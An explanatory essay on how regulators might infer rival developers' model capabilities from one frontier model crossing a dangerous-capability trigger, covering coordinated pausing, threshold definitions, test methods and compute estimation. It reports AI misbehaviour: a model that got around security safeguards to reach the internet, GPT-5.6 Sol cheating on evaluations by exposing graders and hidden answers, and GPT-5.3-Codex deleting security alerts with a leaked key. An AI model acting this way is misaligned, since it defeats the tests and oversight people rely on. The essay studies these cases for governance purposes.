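# Inferring other developers' model capabilities from one frontier model crossing a trigger

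## When one model's result is used to halt other developers' training

Companies test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Under several proposals for governing AI, a bad result from one company's model would halt training at other companies as well, although nobody has tested their models. Whoever orders the halt must infer what those models can do from that single result and whatever outsiders know about the other companies' work.

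Suppose developer A finishes a model, and testers find that it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A regulator had already named that ability as a trigger, a capability level that requires a response once any model reaches it. The finding about A's model is a crossing, and A's model is the trigger model. Four rivals have training runs of similar size under way. The figures below are hypothetical.

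| Developer | Computing planned for pre-training (operations) | Spent so far | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | finished; crossed the trigger |
| B | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | pre-training over, post-training under way |
| C | 0.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.4 × 10²⁷ | halfway through pre-training |
| D | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 0.12 × 10²⁷ | a tenth of the way through |
| E | 0.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.01 × 10²⁷ | first week |

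The regulator now knows from A's result that about 10²⁷ operations of training can be enough to produce this ability. The day before, it might have thought the ability was years away. But B, C, D and E use different data and methods from A, and three of them are nowhere near done training. The regulator won't know whether their models have the ability until someone tests them against the trigger.

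### Compute, scaling laws and tests

The operations in the table are training compute, the arithmetic steps that a developer's chips carry out to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, puts leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. Two models that are nearly equal after pre-training can have quite different skills after post-training.

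A scaling law is a fitted relation between training compute and model performance. As compute rises, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve, and its scores on many tests rise. This regularity is the main reason to think that A's result is evidence about B's model. However, Alaga and Schuett warn in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that new capabilities can emerge unpredictably as models scale up, though they note that other researchers doubt this. If they are right, B's model might lack the ability at the same compute as A's, and C's might acquire it with much less.

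Dangerous-capability tests are meant to find such abilities directly. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the harm, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and record how often it succeeds. The results depend partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out what the model can do through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an outside team, ARC Evals, tested a version of it for dangerous capabilities in this way and concluded that this version had none.

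A regulator who extends A's result to the rivals can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a halt to a run whose model is below the trigger. It leaves expensive hardware idle and helps competitors, although Alaga and Schuett recommend that developers limit the harm by keeping other projects ready to run on that hardware. A miss is a failure to halt a run whose model is above the trigger, so a developer may use or release a dangerous model that nobody has checked. How much evidence a halt needs depends on how bad each mistake would be.

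### Coordinated pausing and the word "similar"

Alaga and Schuett, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out the fullest version of a halt that spreads from one developer to the rest. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and pauses work on similar models.
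3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They pause the development and deployment of similar models too, and hold back related research.
4. The developer contains the failed model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only once they have met set safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, on an agreement among developers, on a shared auditor whose clients all pause if any one model fails, or on law. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle because competitors would be agreeing to withhold products, though Alaga and Schuett think a third party that passes on the notices might reduce the problem. A shared auditor would also help with inferring other developers' capabilities, because it would already have tested earlier models from several developers and could compare them.

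The third step depends on what counts as "similar". Alaga and Schuett suggest that models can resemble each other in architecture, size, training data or compute, but leave the measure and the cut-off to further research. The choice of measure affects which developers have to stop. Measured by planned compute, all four rivals in the table are within 20% of A, and all four stop. Measured by compute already spent, only B is close, because C has used 40% of A's total, D 12% and E 1%. Or suppose that A's model owes its skill at intrusion to a large set of security exercises, and that C is the only rival to have bought the same set. Measured by training data, C is then similar to A and B is not, though outsiders would rarely be able to know this.

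Alaga and Schuett discuss the balance between false alarms and misses only for the tested model. They want a very high danger threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid overlooking a dangerous model, and they leave the balance open. The same trade-off applies when deciding which rivals must stop. Reading "similar" loosely produces false alarms among the rivals, however strict the original test was, while a tight reading means some dangerous models are missed.

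The order of the steps makes this harder. The investigation in the fourth step would best show which other runs are at risk. If it found that the ability came from scale, the rivals' compute would matter most, but if the ability came from one unusual dataset, most rivals' runs might not be at risk. Alaga and Schuett allow the steps to overlap, but the investigation has barely begun when the rivals pause at the third step. The first list of halted runs therefore has to use crude criteria, and whoever runs the scheme would need a way to correct it.

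Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are discovered. The survey statement did not specify whether a lab should pause because of a result in another developer's model, so those who agreed may not all support pausing in that case.

### Treaty drafts

Other proposals would let an international body decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, has drafted a treaty. *Article IV*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, sets out the treaty's training rules. Countries that joined would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and all post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. They would report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an agency before it began, with the training code and an estimate of total compute. If monitoring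 then revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency could pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it judged that work could safely continue.

Article IV does not define a class, the same gap that Alaga and Schuett left. The gap matters less in MIRI's treaty because the agency could demand checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) and test them, whereas a regulator with less information would have to guess. The treaty also already bans training at the frontier. All five runs in the table are roughly a thousand times over the limit, and none could lawfully have started unless the agency's Executive Council had voted an exception. The inference from one run to others would therefore matter mainly for much smaller models.

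The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, is closer to coordinated pausing. Developers could continue above a compute threshold under audit, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. An institute that had just audited A's model would face nearly the same question about B, C, D and E as the regulator.

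### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for US legislation. It rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on using AI to build its successors, and "pacing the frontier".

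Only the last of these bears on untested runs. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei considers two ways to do it. A law could limit the computing power that companies use to increase capability, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain capability without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second, with a government agency setting the capability thresholds. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed column, adds that the agency could block a model for being too capable for its safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger.

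An agency can enforce a compute limit without judging what a model can do, but it can't enforce a capability threshold that way. It can test a finished model before deciding whether to block deployment. To block training in advance, however, it has to judge a model that does not exist yet, and some of its best evidence would be that a rival's model trained with similar compute had crossed the threshold. The agency would therefore be inferring one developer's capabilities from another's result, even without a rule that one company's crossing automatically stops the others.

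So far, companies have paused only their own training. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January, and that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. In Alaga and Schuett's terms, both were individual pauses.

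OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement on the same day as Amodei. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reported that OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

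A shared measure would let the regulator in the example see how close B stood to A without first running a full set of tests. But UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Even comparable figures would measure how well a model predicts text, while the regulator wants to know about its ability to break into networks. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI itself is making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards.

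One of Sacks's objections to this family of proposals is that the compute threshold is too low. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. EconoTimes reported his complaint that this is about 100 times below the real frontier and would burden smaller developers. Hot Air quotes Amodei's answer that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". The bill's threshold determines which developers have duties under the law, not which must halt after a crossing. Still, if a regulator used the same threshold to define "similar", A's result could stop runs with 1% of A's compute, and most of those halts would probably be false alarms.

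He also objects to delay. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as calling approval before release a "DMV for AI" in August, after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. A spreading halt would make delays worse, because one crossing would send four more models to the testers at once.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which covers harm already done and so requires no forecast about untested runs. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), Amodei answers that regulation should be added to liability because neither is enough alone. Alaga and Schuett (2023) reached a compatible view, that a pause may be appropriate only where remedies after the event would not suffice. Whether such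 remedies would suffice seems the right question to argue about, because halting four untested runs is hard to defend when a court could compensate the harm, and much easier to defend when the harm is mass casualties.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar wants to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Officials enforcing such a ban would still have to work out which training runs would produce superintelligence.

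### Dangerous now, dangerous when finished, or within reach

After a crossing, people who want to halt a rival's run may be making any of three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- The rival's model is dangerous now.
- The rival's model will be dangerous when its developer finishes it.
- The rival could soon build a dangerous model, whatever becomes of its present run.

B's model is quite plausibly dangerous now, since B has spent as much compute as A and has only post-training left. E's model is very unlikely to be dangerous yet, because E is in its first week of training. Testing a developer's latest checkpoint can largely settle whether its model is dangerous. There is reason to test quickly, because a developer can use an unreleased model internally and a thief can steal it.

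No test today can show what C's or D's model will be like when training ends. A clean result for C halfway through pre-training is only weak reassurance, because the other half and all of post-training are still to come. Any forecast of C's final model also depends on C's plans, since C might end the run early or add months of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks.

Whether a rival could soon build such a model depends more on the company's chips, staff and know-how than on any particular training run. A company that is training nothing now could still be capable of it. So could E, even if its current run disappoints, because it could start another. Stopping the current run would delay E somewhat but leave its ability to build the model largely unchanged.

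Coordinated pausing combines several measures, and evidence that justifies one may not justify the others. To withdraw a similar model already in use, a regulator needs grounds to think it is dangerous now. To stop a training run partway, the regulator needs only grounds to think the finished model would be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett also want developers to withhold related research, out of concern that others could soon use it to build similar models. A regulator who stops E's run this week because its model is already dangerous is almost certainly wrong about the model. A regulator who expects the finished model to be dangerous may well be right, but most of the run is still ahead, which leaves time to test E's checkpoints.

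## What a crossing shows about the model that crossed

Before the regulator concludes anything about B, C, D or E, it has to know what testers found about A's model. In the example, they watched the model break into a well-defended network. This is a demonstrated crossing, because the model did what the trigger describes. Many real announcements rest on less evidence. Often a developer's tests could not rule out that a model had reached a dangerous level, so the developer applied the safeguards for that level. This kind of precautionary crossing supports much weaker conclusions about other companies' models.

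### Demonstrated and precautionary crossings

OpenAI has announced both kinds of crossing. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out long tasks, as High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several small improvements could add up to a crossing.

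The test results could support either view. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave ChatGPT agent 15 virology questions that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, usually got wrong, and it failed them too. It correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but it still made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that the model had the ability, but thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". He was defending the decision to use strong safeguards, which can be right even if the model is below the threshold. OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5.

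In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary" tests: professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench), and attacks on emulated computer networks (Cyber Range). A model must pass all three to count as High, but passing does not prove that it is. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, and it completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the emulated networks were easier to attack than a hardened target with defenders watching. When the security firm Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, it solved none of them.

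OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. Its chief executive, Altman, was less careful in a post, calling it the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). A regulator who read only that post would have thought OpenAI had demonstrated the capability, when it had classified the model as High only to be cautious.

GPT-6 Astra went from one kind of crossing to the other within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had better evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined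 several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI then declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Even that case required some judgement, because one part of the definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described its expert-led attacks on only one browser and one operating system. But its testers had seen working attacks of the kind the definition describes. The August announcement relied on preliminary test results and expert assessments and reported no such attacks.

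Whether the crossing was demonstrated or precautionary matters for B because any doubt about A's model carries over to B's. Suppose, for illustration, that B's model has a 70% chance of having the ability if A's has it, and a 10% chance if A's does not. After a demonstrated crossing, the regulator should put the chance for B's model at about 70%. If the crossing was precautionary and testers think A's model has a 40% chance of having the ability, the chance for B's model is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%.

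The "cannot rule out" wording causes a further problem. Nobody can rule out an ability in an untested model, so every untested frontier run arguably meets that standard before any model crosses. A regulator that adopted the standard as its trigger for rivals would have grounds to stop all of them at any time.

Precautionary crossings are still informative. GPT-5.3-Codex passed tests that earlier models had failed, and the August warning about Astra proved correct 25 days later. After such a warning, a regulator could reasonably ask to test B's model sooner, but would have a poor case for telling B that its model is probably dangerous.

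### One company's threshold is not another's

Each developer writes its own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the testing group METR (formerly ARC Evals), compares twelve developers' policies. The policies call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities, but those capabilities differ between developers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", and the table shows some of them beside OpenAI's levels.

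| Domain | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | High: could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm | Uplift level 1 (also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats): helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Uplift level 1: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
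| | Critical: without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | |
| AI research | High: performs like a good mid-career research engineer | Acceleration level 1: has been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| | | Automation level 1: can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |

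OpenAI defines its cyber levels by what a model can do, while Google defines its level by how much harm would follow compared with a world without generative AI. To translate between them, a regulator would have to estimate who would use the model, what they would attack and how well the victims could defend themselves. A model that automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets might reach OpenAI's High level but fall short of Google's if defenders could fix the flaws quickly.

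The mismatch is worse in AI research. Google's acceleration level depends on what happened after people used the model, so a model could cross it at one company while an identical model at another did not. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. That finding depends on how Google works as well as on the model, so it would be weak evidence about a rival that had reorganised its research around a similar model.

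Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn before a model reaches a critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Google wrote that it could not rule out the newer Gemini 4 Argon "approaching" the critical levels for cyber and for biological information (quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*). This is weaker than OpenAI's August statement about Astra, since a model can approach a level without reaching it.

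Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL). According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company released the model under ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the degree of help with weapons that calls for them. All three companies have therefore made a "cannot rule out" finding in biology. Each company used different tests and was unable to exclude something different, so the findings are not three confirmations of one fact.

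Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body, describes an emerging consensus among its member firms on core cyber thresholds, but notes that setting and evaluating them can be challenging. Until firms also use common tests, a regulator should work from the tasks the model completed rather than the threshold label. Testers can try to reproduce "escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the host" with B's model, whereas the label "Critical" gives them little to reproduce.

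Scores from different dates also can't always be compared, even within one company. When OpenAI rebuilt its set of hacking puzzles in 2025, models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set.

### How the test was run

Tools, time and the number of attempts all affect whether a model passes. OpenAI describes its test results as lower bounds because better prompts, more fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more capability. For example, during SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, the model apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below those of the older o3.

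Weak elicitation hides abilities, so it cannot be the reason a model crossed a trigger. It can, however, mislead a regulator who compares that model with its rivals. If A's testers spent weeks on elicitation, B's spent an afternoon, and only A crossed, the regulator can infer little about how the two models compare.

The meaning of a pass depends on how many attempts the model gets. OpenAI counts a Cyber Range scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, if the trials are independent. That rule may be right for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but the risk is much smaller for a defender who locks out intruders after one failure. OpenAI scores CVE-Bench by the average success rate of a single attempt, to measure consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex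 scored 87%.

The software around a model, often called a scaffold or harness, supplies its tools and manages its memory. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding software, with up to 1,000 turns per challenge, and restarted it when it gave up. It succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, while the older GPT-5.2-thinking succeeded in 100% in a different harness. The older model may have been better at these tasks, or its harness may have helped it. A regulator comparing A with B would face the same uncertainty if the two models were tested in different harnesses.

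Test results also depend on the level of access. OpenAI obtained Astra's published results on its internal exploit benchmark with the special access it gives to approved defenders, not with the default version. Its *Safety overview* (2026) accordingly qualifies the Critical finding with the words "with the right tools and access". For an untested run, the less restricted version is the relevant one, because a developer's staff or a thief may be able to use the model without the public safeguards.

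Other features of a test can make a model look more capable than it is. A model with web access may find the answers online, and public test problems may have been in its training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. These results made the original score much more believable.

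### When the model cheats

A model can also pass by exploiting a mistake in the test. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

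METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. If a regulator had set a trigger at 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol crossed it would have depended only on the scoring rule. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

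METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from Anthropic. There may have been no leap in capability, but someone who trusted the 270-hour figure would have inferred one and thought that rivals might soon repeat it.

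Whether cheating should count depends on which ability the trigger covers. Extracting hidden source code is a failure if the test is whether a model can write long programs, but it is some evidence of skill at breaking into systems. In one of OpenAI's Cyber Range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key that testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and completed the task. The model failed after OpenAI removed the key, and OpenAI recorded a fail. Real networks contain careless mistakes too, so a regulator can still learn something about the model's intrusion skills from the first attempt, but little about a rival's model unless that model had the same opportunity.

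METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If so, two testing teams could get different results from the same model even if they scored it the same way.

### What produced the crossing

Once the regulator is satisfied that A's model has the ability, it needs to know why. It has reason to expect the ability in other developers' models only if those developers share the cause.

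If scale produced the ability, B is at serious risk of crossing the trigger too, and C and D may cross it as their training runs progress. If a private dataset produced it, rivals without similar data might not reach the trigger at the same scale.

Tools apply to the widest range of models. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that gained little from finding and combining several sources, and better on tasks that gained a lot. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the model's ability to search and work through sources. A rival could add such tools to a model it has already trained, so halting its training runs might not remove the danger.

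New training methods are harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes that model as the company's first trained to use "compaction", which lets it continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* reports further gains from compaction in GPT-5.2-Codex, along with much stronger cyber abilities. The next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, also uses compaction and was the first that OpenAI treated as High. This sequence doesn't show that compaction caused the crossing, or that rivals without it are safe, because other things changed as well. For instance, OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex combined the coding skill of one earlier model with the reasoning and professional knowledge of another.

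METR looked for changes in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's architecture, in what its training rewarded and in what it had access to, and found none that were critical to the risks it was assessing. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged this to be on the existing trend. An on-trend result suggests that a model reflects general progress, which rivals probably share. A jump above the trend would be a reason to look for a cause specific to its developer, although rivals might have found the same thing.

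Experiments on A's own models could show more about the cause. Testers could give A's previous model the new tools, and if it also broke into the network, the tools would be the likely cause. They could also take the tools away from the new model, or test a copy saved before post-training. If the ability appeared only after reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, B's unfinished post-training would matter more than its completed pre-training. Causes can also combine, as when a new method works only on a very large model, so a single experiment may not be enough. *Path to Astra* describes what Astra can do without attributing its cyber abilities to scale, data or method, so outsiders have little basis for judging which rivals are close behind.

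Before inferring anything about B, C, D or E, the regulator should therefore establish:

- what A's model did, against which targets and with how much human help, and whether testers saw the ability or merely failed to exclude it;
- whose threshold the model crossed, and what the definition requires;
- the tools, access, computing budget and number of attempts that testers allowed;
- how they scored cheating and dealt with leaked answers, and whether another reasonable rule would reverse the result;
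- how A's previous model performs on the same test under the same conditions;
- the most likely cause of the ability, and which rivals share it.

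## Estimating the training compute of a run from outside

The table of five developers listed every run's compute as known. A real regulator could get A's figure from A, but for the rivals it might have only press reports and a rough idea of how many chips they rent. It has to estimate the rivals' compute before it can halt runs of "similar compute".

*Estimation*, the methods page for the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, describes two main ways to estimate a run's training compute from outside. One starts from the size of the model and its training data, and the other starts from the chips and how long they ran.

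### Counting from the model or from the chips

The first method uses the formula

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads in training, counting repeats. Processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters that reads 50 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁶, operations (FLOP).

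Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, using the total gives a compute estimate ten times too high.

Epoch prefers this method when it has the information, because it doesn't require a guess about how efficiently the chips ran. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied the formula to 809 language models released up to March 2025. A developer that keeps its model's size and data secret leaves outsiders with the second method:

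training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch puts it at around 30–50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Here is the same cluster with other assumptions, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP:

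| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, even though the number and type of chips are the same throughout. Neither the utilisation nor the duration assumption is easy to check. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it broke down the growth of training compute into its causes. It attributes about a third of that growth since 2018 to longer runs, so the durations of older runs are a poor guide.

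Peak speed also depends on the number format. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers but about half as many on 16-bit numbers. An outsider who doesn't know which format a developer used could be wrong by another factor of two.

Epoch labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative" according to whether it expects, with 90% probability, the true value to lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively. An estimate can still count as confident if only the utilisation is unknown. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

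These margins are far too wide for some rules a regulator might want. All four rivals in the example were within 20% of A by planned compute, but even a confident estimate can't show that two runs are within 20% of each other. The regulator could narrow the margin by using A's records. If A achieved 38% utilisation on a certain chip, that figure is a better guess for B's run on the same chip than a range of 30% to 50%. Asking B for its training logs would be better still.

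Epoch sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores instead, based on how much compute other models needed to reach similar scores. A regulator can't use these estimates to infer capability from compute, because the reasoning would be circular. Epoch recommends excluding them from studies of how compute relates to benchmark scores. If the regulator has B's scores, it should use them directly.

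### What the public record shows for recent models

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary, which predates GPT-6 Astra, was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute estimates for closed 2026 models are scarce. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute figures for recent models, so it could not determine whether extra compute explained that model's jump in capability.

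Some of the inputs for Astra are public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained it on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". An NVLink72 system is a rack of 72 chips. Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* reported this as 100,000 systems, while TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reported it as over 100,000 chips. The two readings differ by a factor of 72.

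The smaller number is almost certainly right. According to Soha, it matches what OpenAI announced. The larger number would require 7.2 million chips, with the computing power of about 18 million H100s, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s across all its work at the end of 2025.

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days, without a source, and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The cost can't be used to check the duration, because it comes from multiplying that duration by an hourly price per chip.

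These inputs allow a rough calculation, which should not be mistaken for a published estimate. Epoch counts one Grace Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100s, which gives a peak of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers. If 100,000 of these chips ran for 90 days at 30% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, training Astra took about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they ran for 120 days at 50% on 8-bit numbers, it took about 2.6 × 10²⁷. Sacks's figure of roughly 10²⁷ for leading models falls inside this range, but so would a figure twice as high.

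A developer's total computing power limits the size of any one training run. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total from the electrical power the company disclosed, then checked it against the company's spending on cloud computing. The two methods agreed closely for the end of 2025. All of that hardware, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A real run would use much less. According to Epoch, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or to serving users.

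Ceilings are more helpful for ruling out small developers. A company with 50,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP on the same assumptions, so a regulator could be fairly confident that it had not secretly trained a model as large as A's in the last quarter.

The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. An OpenAI memo to investors implied that Anthropic had about 75% as much data-centre power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but Anthropic spent only about 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Faster growth late in the year, cheaper chips, or bias in the power figure, which came from a competitor, could explain the difference. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

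### Why a single total misleads

Even an exact figure for training compute can mislead about which model is more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Post-training explains this. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then new methods produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and extra post-training became much more valuable. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch warns that this tenfold saving is a rough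 figure from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and computing power for the experiments this required, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

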